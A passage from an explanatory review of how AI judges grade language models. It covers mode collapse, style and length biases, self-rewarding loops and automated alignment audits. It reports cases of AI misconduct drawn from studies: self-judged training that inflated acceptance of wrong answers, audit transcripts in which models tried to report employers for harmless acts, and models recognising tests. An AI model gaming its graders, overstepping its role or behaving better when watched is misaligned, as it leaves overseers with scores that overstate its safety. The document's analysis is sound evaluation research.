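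Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Measured with the other family's base model, the tuned Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising per token than those from Zephyr's own base model. The drop for OLMo-2 was 7% to 9%.

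The stories also became more familiar to tuned models than to base models. For stories by OLMo-2's base model, the fully tuned model's perplexity was about 54% higher than the base model's. For stories written after DPO, it was about 43% lower. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the base model was scoring its own stories, but the stories written after the supervised stage fell in between, as expected. Zephyr's stories showed the same order. Largely the same stories were familiar to the other family's tuned model, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80, which suggests a shared chatbot style.

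Nik Khah and Bahreini show directly, for two small model families, that tuning makes a model's stories more familiar to tuned models. They don't quite show that mode collapse has this effect, because they measured how predictable each story was, not how many different stories a model told, and a model could tell twenty different stories in equally predictable prose.

### Does tuning give judges the same taste?

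Almost all judges in use are tuned models, so the first half of the third step is true. The second half is that the training that narrows a model's writing also makes it favor predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having each copy judge 200 pairs of stories from the other family. They estimated how much a judge's probability of choosing a story rose with the story's predictability, holding length fixed.

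Tuning barely changed this preference. When judges were asked which story was better, no tuned judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point in the best estimates. The upper limit of the 95% interval was an increase of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

Other biases changed more. Zephyr's preference for longer stories, for example, more than doubled. When asked which text was more creative, none of the tuned judges still reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. The judge from Zephyr's supervised stage chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Asking a small tuned judge to reward creativity is therefore a poor way to correct any preference it may have for predictable text.

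The study has an important weakness. The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, and later stages write more predictably, so a liking for predictable prose is hard to separate from a liking for whatever else tuning changes. The obvious solution is to take one writer at one stage and find pairs of equally good stories that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs in three ways:

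- They asked the model for a story to which it would give a probability below 10%. The stories were no less predictable.
- They raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3. The stories became much less predictable but also worse. Four of them scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the four ordinary stories paired with them all scored 5.
- They searched ordinary stories for pairs that already differed. Two of the four less predictable stories they read scored 1 and 2.

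They therefore ran no judge on these pairs. In a blind reading of eight pairs, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six. The sample is tiny, but it supports the objection that a preference for predictable text may often be correct.

### How judges rate equally good answers

Even judges that don't favor familiar text could narrow a model by giving different scores to equally good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, 15 to each of 50 open questions. They correlated the average human rating with three kinds of automatic score: how predictable the answer was to each of 56 language models, scores from six reward models, and grades from two judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus (an open model built for grading).

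The table gives the average correlations. The second and third rows cover only the 40% of answers with the most similar human ratings, selected in two ways. The last two rows cover only the 30 answers on which raters disagreed most, by two definitions of disagreement.

| Answers included | Predictability | Reward models | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Similar ratings, selected within each question | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
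| Similar ratings, selected across all questions | 0.149 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Most disagreement, by entropy | −0.108 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Most disagreement, by share outside the majority | 0.114 | 0.378 | 0.188 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores match human ratings less well when answers are similar in quality or raters disagree. They also argue that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people rate about equally, and so teach models a narrow idea of quality. The weaker correlations can't establish this second claim. A perfect judge would give equally good answers equal scores, and its correlation with human ratings would still be close to zero, because the small remaining differences in those ratings are mostly noise. A better test would compare the spread of a judge's scores for such answers with the spread of the human ratings.

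The size of the drop also depends on how the answers are selected. Reward models do barely worse on similar answers selected within each question, but if the correlation then pools all 50 questions, differences between questions could keep it from falling. The results for disagreement range from −0.073 to 0.378 for reward models, and with only 30 answers a correlation has a standard error of about 0.19. Jiang and colleagues' claim that their findings are consistent across methods is too strong.

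This experiment did not compare repeated answers with varied ones or test whether judges prefer the most common answer, so it is not evidence that judges reward collapse. The top row shows that even over all 750 answers, the scores track human ratings only loosely, with GPT-4o's correlation reaching 0.434 at best. With agreement that loose, equally good answers will probably often receive different rewards, and tuning with a weak KL penalty magnifies such differences. This could narrow a model even if its judge did not favor familiar text.

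### Rewarding the variety a judge reports

A judge that looks at many answers together can measure variety, which an average of single scores can't do. Lee and colleagues had a GPT-5.2 judge sort correct solutions to a mathematics problem by approach. It agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 pairs of solutions, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

A judge's sorting of solutions by approach then served as a reward in training. A smaller Qwen3.5 model did the sorting because GPT-5.2 was too expensive to run throughout. Each correct solution earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of solutions in its group. If eight solutions all use one approach, each earns 0.35, and if they split evenly between two approaches, each earns 0.50. Two other versions used slightly different formulas.

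The model being trained was Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions, according to the judge used in training and a GPT-5.2 judge that was not used in training.

| Training | Qwen judge (used in training) | GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Reward for correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Correctness plus the 1/√n bonus | 1.66 | 1.43 |
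| Correctness plus the other two bonuses | 1.71 and 1.79 | 1.49 and 1.50 |

With the 1/√n bonus, variety fell 18% below the base model's level according to the Qwen judge and 38% below it according to GPT-5.2. With the other two bonuses, the Qwen judge counted slightly more approaches than after training on correctness alone, while GPT-5.2 counted fewer with all three. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge would group separately, without using more approaches. The underlying training method doesn't explain the drop, because the same method with a bonus for using different equations ended at 1.88 by GPT-5.2's count.

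A judge can measure variety reasonably well in models that haven't trained on its verdicts, but its count becomes unreliable once it serves as the reward. The experiment used only one small model, and every training run used a judge from the same developer, so the result can't show whether that relationship mattered.

### When a model supplies its own reward

The last step of the argument is an inference, and experiments support only parts of it. The clearest theoretical case is *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which analyses repeated training in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability the model already gives it. If each round also has a KL penalty of strength b for moving away from the current model, the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

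new probability ∝ (current probability)^(1 + 1/b)

With b = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model compares time to a river with probability 0.60 and to a thief with probability 0.40, the river's probability rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. The model collapses even though the answers are equally good. But this reward depends only on familiarity, whereas a judge's grades also depend on other qualities. How much familiarity contributes to those grades is disputed.

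A model that trains on its own verdicts can inflate its scores. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. In a control that rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate did not inflate. Unrelated judges also accepted wrong answers more often after the self-judged training, with Gemma-3-12B's rate rising from 76% to 92%. The inflation was much smaller when the model could reason before answering, because far fewer of its answers were wrong.

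These results support the claim that judge scores overstate the quality of a model trained on them, but they concern correctness, not variety. Some remedies that work for correctness might make collapse worse on open questions. When Zhou required the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9%. A judge that had committed to a river as its metaphor for time might likewise reject an answer that compared time to a thief.

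Rewarding a model for matching the answer that most of its own earlier samples gave carries a similar risk. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that this reward worked about as well as an answer key on factual questions. But if the request were to name a fruit, it would reward only the fruit the model already named most often.

Yue and Vance also provide the best evidence that a judge's preferences pass to the model it trains. In 814 training runs, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with that judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of the former-state questions it had previously got right, but only 5% of the present-day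 ones. The gap between the two groups was more than twice as large in the model's refusals as in the judge's rejections. The overall refusal rate would not have revealed this, because models trained with random rejections of similar strictness refused about as often.

Preferences about form also carried over. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama's answers to one set of questions doubled in length. Judges can therefore pass on both a skeptical stance on a subject and a preference about length, and the trained model can exaggerate what it learns. A preference for familiar text could plausibly spread the same way, but Yue and Vance did not test this.

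Some loops also train the judge. In Meta-Rewarding, which the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes, one model writes answers, ranks them, and compares its own judgments to produce training data for its judging. The gains slowed in later rounds, which the survey attributes to a likely mismatch between text written by models and text written by people. Less varied answers could also slow the gains, because when all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them. That would keep the collapse from getting worse, but it wouldn't restore the lost variety.

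### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on the same open-ended prompts, with the same KL penalty, and changing only the judge. One copy would learn from a judge in its own family and another from an unrelated judge that agrees with human raters equally well. A third would learn from the related judge's scores with the part that familiarity predicts removed. The researchers would sample many answers to each prompt, keep those that people consider good, and count the different ideas. They would also need to compare the copies at equal average quality, since a copy that had learned more from its reward might be narrower for that reason.

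If the argument is right, the copy trained on the related judge's scores should end up with the fewest ideas, and removing familiarity from those scores should preserve more of them. If all three copies narrow equally, the cause is more likely to be reward maximisation in general than a preference shared by the judge and the writer.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) varies how a judge grades during open-ended training, then has a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, evaluate the results. It compares the trained models by their average rubric scores, which can't show a loss of variety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains a Qwen model for caregiving conversations with rewards from a larger Qwen judge. To check whether the model was just learning Qwen's preferred style, it also has DeepSeek-V3.2 score the finished model and measures how closely the two judges agree.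 Their agreement wouldn't show how many different responses the model can still give.

The mathematics experiment by Lee and colleagues is closer, because it used a related judge in training and an outside judge to count the different approaches. Repeating it with an unrelated judge in training would show whether the relationship matters, at least for mathematics.

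## When high judge scores do not mean better alignment

A judge's score is a valid measure of alignment if it changes with alignment and not with something else. A judge that adds half a point to every answer still ranks models correctly. If it adds the half point only to answers with bulleted lists, a model can rise in the ranking by using more bulleted lists.

Scores can lose validity in three ways. A judge may reward the wrong feature, such as a confident tone instead of accuracy. It may assess the right feature but have the same weakness as the tested model, and so miss that model's mistakes. Or the score may omit part of what it is meant to measure. For example, an average over single answers doesn't measure how varied the answers are. The right fix depends on the cause, since clearer instructions might stop a judge from rewarding tone but won't help it detect an error that it would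 make itself.

### Rewarding presentation

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined whether judges' preferences track more concrete measures of alignment. It compared how eight leading models ranked on four tests. HELM and LiveBench have questions with known answers, Chatbot Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard uses a GPT-4 judge.

| Tests compared | Correlation |
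|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench (both answer keys) | 0.94 |
| Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard (human votes and a judge) | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena and HELM | 0.68 |
| Chatbot Arena and LiveBench | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard and LiveBench | 0.51 |
| Arena-Hard and HELM | 0.40 |

The judge's ranking was closer to the human voters' ranking than to either answer key. The voters' ranking also differed from the answer keys, though by less. With only eight models, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.40 correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so the table can't show that judge scores are unrelated to accuracy.

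To find out what the judges rewarded, Feuer and colleagues changed the Arena-Hard prompt so that the judge also compared answers on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation with the overall verdict was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

The 0.999 correlation doesn't prove that style decides the verdict. The same judge gave all the ratings, and a good overall impression of an answer may raise all its scores. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, which makes any correlation with safety hard to detect.

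Another experiment by Feuer and colleagues is more informative because it changed the answers. They took the best-scoring model's answers, altered every one in a single respect, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The last column applies each loss to a model that started with a score of 50.

| Change to every answer | Loss | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, no unusual words | 8% | 46 |
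| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 43.5 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% | 18.5 |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% | 2 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the factual change affects only one. Users would also dislike an obnoxious assistant. And the judge may have scored the false answers too highly because it lacked the information to identify the error, not because it favored style. Still, a score that falls by only 13% when every answer contains an important error is a poor measure of honesty.

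Feuer and colleagues proposed a replacement built from 19 existing benchmarks with answer keys, which uses tests of world knowledge to measure honesty. That measure also has a validity problem, because a model can know the truth and still mislead a user. Feuer and colleagues concede that honesty involves more than knowledge.

These judges are old, but newer tests have found similar weaknesses. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified twelve potential biases and measured them by automatically modifying the material that judges see. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also tested twelve biases and found that many of them severely affected most judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the stronger judges, was still highly susceptible to several.

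Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of the same title by Liu and colleagues) measured several biases in five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was at most 0.04. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral on length.

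*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from cases where a judge and human raters disagreed, instead of a ready-made list of biases. Its method, HUB-J, looks for features that explain the disagreements. It then adds one of these features to an answer in cases where the judge and raters had agreed, and records whether the judge's verdict changes. The search for features drew on 1,830 cases from five public datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, a news report on the November 2026 version.

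Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. An emphasis on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. The mean of the five is 16.0%; the news report's summary mistakenly gives the figure for lists, 28.6%, as the mean. For GPT-4o, lists reversed 39.4% of verdicts, and changes in length reversed 36.6% in a separate test. A statistical correction undid about a third of the shifts that the preprint attributes to bias.

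A reversal isn't always a mistake, because a list can make an answer clearer or more complete, and human raters might have changed their verdicts too. Some verdicts would probably also change after a rewrite that added nothing, so the 8% for jargon could be mostly instability. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the effects may differ in size for current judges.

GPT-4o was nearly neutral on length in Soumik's test, but changes in length reversed more than a third of its verdicts here. These results can both be true if changes in length push its verdicts in both directions. A larger test would average out reversals that cancel, but it would not remove a bias such as a consistent preference for lists.

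### Judges and models with the same blind spot

A judge can also fail because it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. The clearest cases in the earlier evidence were models checking their own wrong answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) suggests that something similar may happen between models from different developers.

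Contreras gave 25 models from 17 developers a 300-item questionnaire about their own behaviour, which each model answered 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. One of them, responsiveness, covers adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the request. The models then answered 20 ordinary prompts five times each, which gave 2,500 answers. On the same traits, 151 people rated 300 of these answers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated answers from its own developer's models.

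For responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire against judges would conclude that models describe themselves fairly well, but checking it against people would make it look almost worthless. The association with the judges remained after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so the usual corrections for style would not have exposed the problem.

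One possible explanation is that tuning trains models from different developers toward a similar standard for a good assistant, which shapes both how they describe themselves and what they score highly in other models. If so, using another company's model as the judge would not remove the error.

The evidence for this is weak. For responsiveness, the difference between the correlation with judges (0.53) and with people (0.18) only just passes the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.042), and responsiveness was one of five traits. Averaged over all five, the self-descriptions correlated nearly the same with the judges (0.13) as with people (0.09). The human scores were also noisier, because they rested on a median of 37 ratings per model. Correcting for unreliability raises the 0.18 to 0.26, so noise explains some of the gap but probably not all. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive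 but not established.

The results are more reassuring for guardedness (how cautious a model is), the trait closest to safety. Human and judge ratings of it correlated fairly well, at 0.63, and neither matched the models' descriptions of themselves, so the judges were not simply repeating those descriptions.

### Which definition of safety a judge applies

Evaluators often treat safety as a yes-or-no property. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six questions, such as whether an answer is safe, whether it is helpful and whether it contains enough warnings. GPT-4o mini wrote 300 answers to requests about regulated advice (such as finance) and automated decisions, and 56 to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. Six judges graded these answers in English and in translations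 into five other languages.

The judges agreed more closely on violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other five judges passed most of them. The same answers could therefore look almost entirely safe or mostly unsafe, depending on the judge.

A judge's consistency with itself can be misleading here. GPT-4o mini gave the advice the same safety verdict in every case and every language, but a judge that passes everything is also perfectly consistent. Two judges that each passed 98% of answers at random would agree on about 96% of them (0.98² + 0.02²). Agreement corrected for chance was lower on advice than on violence. For the safety question, each judge's agreement with itself across languages ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 on violence and from 0.09 to 0.58 on advice, leaving out GPT-4o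 mini. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that this correction becomes unstable when nearly all verdicts are the same.

They conclude that judges are unreliable at spotting unsafe advice. But the study had no human verdicts to compare with, so it can't show which judges were wrong. Haiku may have been applying a stricter policy correctly. The disagreement does show that the judges applied different definitions of "safe", and that a safety score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator defines the term.

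The obvious solution is to put a definition in the prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges would follow one. They first gave the judges an ordinary safety policy, but accuracy was about the same, or slightly higher, without it. The judges may have already agreed with the policy, or they may have ignored it.

To tell these apart, Alloula and colleagues changed the policy. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including neutral requests for information. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, but following the new policies would have required them to change more than 15%.

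The judges could understand the new rules, but they adapted poorly when the rules changed what counts as unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues removed every reference to safety and asked for the same sorting into "class 1" and "class 2", the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most also did well under a policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe. The judges could use new facts too, since explanations of recent slang improved their accuracy on prompts that contained it.

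Some of that resistance may be deliberate, because a developer doesn't want a prompt to stop its model from treating self-harm as dangerous. The changed policies were also cruder than most organisations would write. But a company or country with its own standard needs a judge that applies it. Alloula and colleagues give the example of requests about alcohol, which are unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and unremarkable elsewhere. If an evaluator writes a local policy into the prompt, the score may still mostly reflect the policy of the company that trained the judge.

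### Automated alignment audits

Alignment audits show how these problems could affect a real decision about a model. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to test, such as an assistant finding evidence of fraud in its employer's files. One model, the auditor, plans the test and simulates everything that the model under study, called the target, interacts with. The auditor can write the system prompt, send messages as a user, and invent tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception and sycophancy.

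The first published run covered 14 models and 111 instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic described its metrics as inherently reductive and recommended reading transcripts as well as tracking the numbers.

That advice matters because bad results are easier to check than good ones. In some transcripts, models tried to report their employers for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anyone can read one of these transcripts and decide whether the behaviour is a problem, whatever score the judge gave it. A low average is harder to check because it is reliable only if the judge caught the failures in transcripts that nobody read.

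Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It also runs a larger internal audit of similar design and features the results prominently in its system cards, which report tests of new models. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit. The September card for Mythos 5.1 reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour, so Anthropic does publish unfavourable results from its own judges. The regression shows that the audit can distinguish between Claude models, but not that their scores are at the right level, since a judge that was equally lenient with all of them would still find the regression.

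Anthropic's internal audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 ran about 2,300 sessions per model. Until then, Anthropic had always used an earlier Claude model as the investigator, partly to prevent models from grading themselves leniently. This time it used both a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced safeguards and Mythos Preview itself, which was much better at drawing out bad behaviour. Each investigator also scored the sessions it had run. Anthropic found no sign that either favoured itself. There was no metric on which one investigator rated Mythos Preview significantly worse than an older model while the other rated it significantly better.

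The audit of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 used the same arrangement, with about 2,600 sessions per model. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful acted as investigators and also did the scoring. Opus 4.7 also summarised transcripts from its successor's training and graded how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles.

The objection to this design is that models from one family may agree because similar training gave them the same assumptions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 scenarios. A judge with unrelated weaknesses might miss one and report nine, while a judge from the same family might miss six and report four, because similar reasoning would have led it to the same behaviour. If a second judge from the family missed the same six, it would also report four, and the agreement would seem to confirm the wrong count.

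Anthropic acknowledges that the grades for following its principles may inherit the grader's biases, but doubts that this explains much of Opus 4.8's strong results. It cites its self-preference evaluation, but that evaluation measures only the effect of a label. Two Claude judges provide less independent evidence than two judges normally would, though this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 misbehaves more than the card reports.

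The best reply is that Anthropic also publishes scores from judges made by different companies. For Mythos Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 acted as auditors in Petri 2.0, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored every transcript. An early version of Mythos Preview scored at or near the top on the safety metrics, although Anthropic considered that version generally weaker than the final one. Two outside organizations, Meridian Labs (the nonprofit that now maintains Petri) and the UK AI Security Institute, tested Opus 4.8 with judges from the same three companies. They found it the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly every metric.

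This is a strong reply to the objection that only Claude judges favor Claude models. If the Claude judge on the panel were 0.6 points too generous and the other two were accurate, the average would be only 0.2 points too high. But the cards report only the average. Separate scores from each judge would show whether the Claude judge is more generous.

The panel does less to correct errors that all three judges share. The models that scored Mythos Preview are the same three that Contreras used as judges. On responsiveness, the tested models' descriptions of themselves matched those judges' ratings better than they matched human ratings, which may point to a shared bias. Misconduct is more clearly defined than responsiveness, so the panel may well judge it better, but neither card compares its scores with human readings of the same transcripts. The external runs are also smaller. The Opus 4.8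 run had 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many as the internal audit, and used only simulated tools.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even a perfect judge will give it a score that overstates how well it behaves elsewhere. Opus 4.8 could readily tell fully simulated audit sessions from real internal use when Anthropic asked it to.

### What the average leaves out

An audit with accurate judges can still miss a loss of variety. The metrics in the Opus 4.8 card cover dozens of behaviours, including support for users' independent decisions and high-quality creative work, but none counts how many different good answers a model gives to an open question. The behaviour consistency metric measures how similarly a model acts when the same scenario is repeated. Developers want that consistency when a model refuses to help with weapons, but a model that had collapsed onto one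 answer to questions on which reasonable people disagree would also score high.

Narrowness is an alignment failure in such cases because alignment includes serving people whose values differ. Suppose many users ask whether to take a better job abroad or stay near their ageing parents. Given their own values, moving is the better choice for 60% of them and staying for the other 40%. The judge gives either recommendation 9 out of 10 when it is well argued.

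Two models both average 9 from the judge, so the score doesn't distinguish them. One always advises users to move, which is suitable advice for 60% of them. The other finds out what matters to each user and advises accordingly, so nearly everyone gets suitable advice.

Random variety would not solve this. A model that recommended moving 60% of the time, whoever asked, would suit only 52% of users on the first try (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The collapsed model, which always recommends the majority's choice, would suit 60% however many times they asked. With the random model, users who asked again could get a different answer, and after three independent tries about 88% would have seen the advice that suits them. But variety is only part of what matters. A model also has to give the right answer for the person asking, and the experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that heavy one-sided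 training can damage that ability as well.

A judge with a fixed view of its own can even score the worse model higher. Suppose it gives 9 to advice to move and 7 to equally good advice to stay. The model that always recommends moving still averages 9, while the one that adapts to its users falls to 8.2. Alloula and colleagues found that some judges kept their own idea of safety, which makes this more than a theoretical possibility, but they did not measure how judges treat advice about careers and families.

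A judge can assess some of this within a single answer, such as whether an answer to a political question mentions opposing views. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 mentions them substantially more often than Opus 4.7. But according to the card, the model's answers to contested questions can also shift towards the view most associated with the language of the request. This variation follows the user's language rather than the user's values, so it doesn't help an Arabic speaker who disagrees with the view most common among Arabic speakers.

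### Human raters are an imperfect standard too

Judges often agree with people. Zheng and colleagues' GPT-4 judge agreed with human voters about as often as the voters agreed with each other, and Alloula and colleagues note that strong judges often reach or exceed that level on standard benchmarks. In Contreras's study, the correlation between human and judge scores averaged 0.51 over the five traits, which is substantial given how noisy the human scores were.

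However, comparing judges with people can make the judges look better than they are. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) had three annotators rate each of 198 answers and compared the judge with the average of the three. The judge's correlation with that average was 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was, both higher than the agreement between individual annotators. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings.

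A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.30. A fourth person, no better than the others, would have an expected correlation with the average of the first three of

0.30 ÷ √((1 + 2 × 0.30) ÷ 3) = 0.41

A judge that scored 0.41 against the average would be only as good as one more human rater, even though it would seem to beat the raters. It would still be useful, because a judge costs much less than another rater.

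Disagreement with people doesn't always count against a judge either. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that the disagreement may come from a bias in the human ratings, or from a difference that is neither good nor bad. Individual raters in Contreras's study agreed only modestly with each other, at 0.18 to 0.43 depending on the trait. In the comparison by Feuer and colleagues, human votes only partly matched which models answered factual questions correctly.

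The right standard depends on the claim the score is meant to support. An answer key should overrule both the judge and the voters on whether an answer is true. Users' own ratings are the standard for whether an answer suits them, even when those ratings are inconsistent, and a judge that disagrees with them is measuring something other than suitability.

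## What corrects the judges and what makes lost variety visible

Evaluators can correct for biased judging by changing the judge's instructions, adding other judges or adjusting the scores afterwards. Each method removes only some causes of error. Mode collapse needs a separate remedy because scoring answers one at a time can't reveal it.

### Choosing on one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by splitting the verdict into five smaller ones. The judge compares two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the answer that wins at least three wins the comparison. A familiar layout may sway an overall verdict, but it should have less influence on a narrow question such as which answer is more accurate.

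Yang and colleagues tried this on the four judges that had favoured themselves most on equally good answers, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Much of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The bias of the other three must have fallen by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the mean. The judges could still tell good answers from bad ones about as well as before. Asking them to reason before giving a single verdict sometimes raised the bias slightly.

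It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the splitting. Yang and colleagues describe the original procedure once as a one-letter choice between the answers and elsewhere as a separate score for each answer. If they started from separate scores, the new method also changed the judging format.

A majority vote can strengthen a bias. Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers on five qualities and independently picks its own answer 60% of the time on each. Its own answer will then win on at least three qualities 68% of the time. The method therefore works only if the narrow questions weaken the preference. They probably won't when the judge repeats the error that produced its answer, since it will then rate that answer as more accurate and more logical as well.

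Counting the five choices in software is safer than asking the judge for a final verdict. According to *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), many widely used judges do not faithfully follow the scoring scheme they receive, so an overall verdict may not match the separate ratings.

### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik compared nine strategies, including presenting the answers in both orders, adding a rubric and asking for step-by-step reasoning. The "combined" strategy uses all three. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the reference on 400 human-rated pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive.

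| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, reasoning only | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

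The combined strategy helped three judges on MT-Bench but hurt three on LLMBar. Much of the difference arises because the strategy counts a verdict as a tie if it changes with the order of the answers. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a tie is often right there, but it is always wrong on LLMBar. Presenting both orders therefore works well for comparing models of similar quality but poorly for deciding which of two answers contains an error.

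Better agreement with people did not always come with less bias. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement most, but on pairs with the same content, Claude's preference for formatted text over plain prose was 0.73 with that strategy and 0.68 with the plain prompt. Reasoning alone lowered this preference to 0.49. But reasoning also gave GPT-4o, which had been neutral on length, a preference of 0.26 for longer answers. No strategy reduced the preference for length in every judge, and none of these figures measures self-preference.

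### Panels and shared errors

An evaluator can also average the scores of several judges. To see what this achieves, split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. If the separate parts are independent and vary equally,

variance of the panel's error = shared variance + separate variance ÷ number of judges

Suppose the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and each separate part 0.8. A single judge's error then has a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0.

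| Judges in the panel | Typical error of the average (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 |

More judges remove the separate errors but never the 0.6 that they share. If every judge overrates confident answers, so does the average.

Leaving a model's relatives off its panel removes family bias but can be unfair in another way, because different models then face different judges. Suppose the judge from family A marks 0.5 points too high, the judge from B marks correctly, and the judge from C marks 0.5 points too low. A's model, graded by B and C, averages 0.25 points too low, while C's model, graded by A and B, averages 0.25 points too high. Evaluators therefore need to correct for each judge's leniency before comparing models. Excluding relatives also doesn't remove any bias a judge has toward unrelated models that were trained on its text.

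*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that near-duplicates don't dominate a panel. This is sensible, but correlation alone can't show whether judges agree because they are near-duplicates or because they are right.

### Agreement among models is not agreement with people

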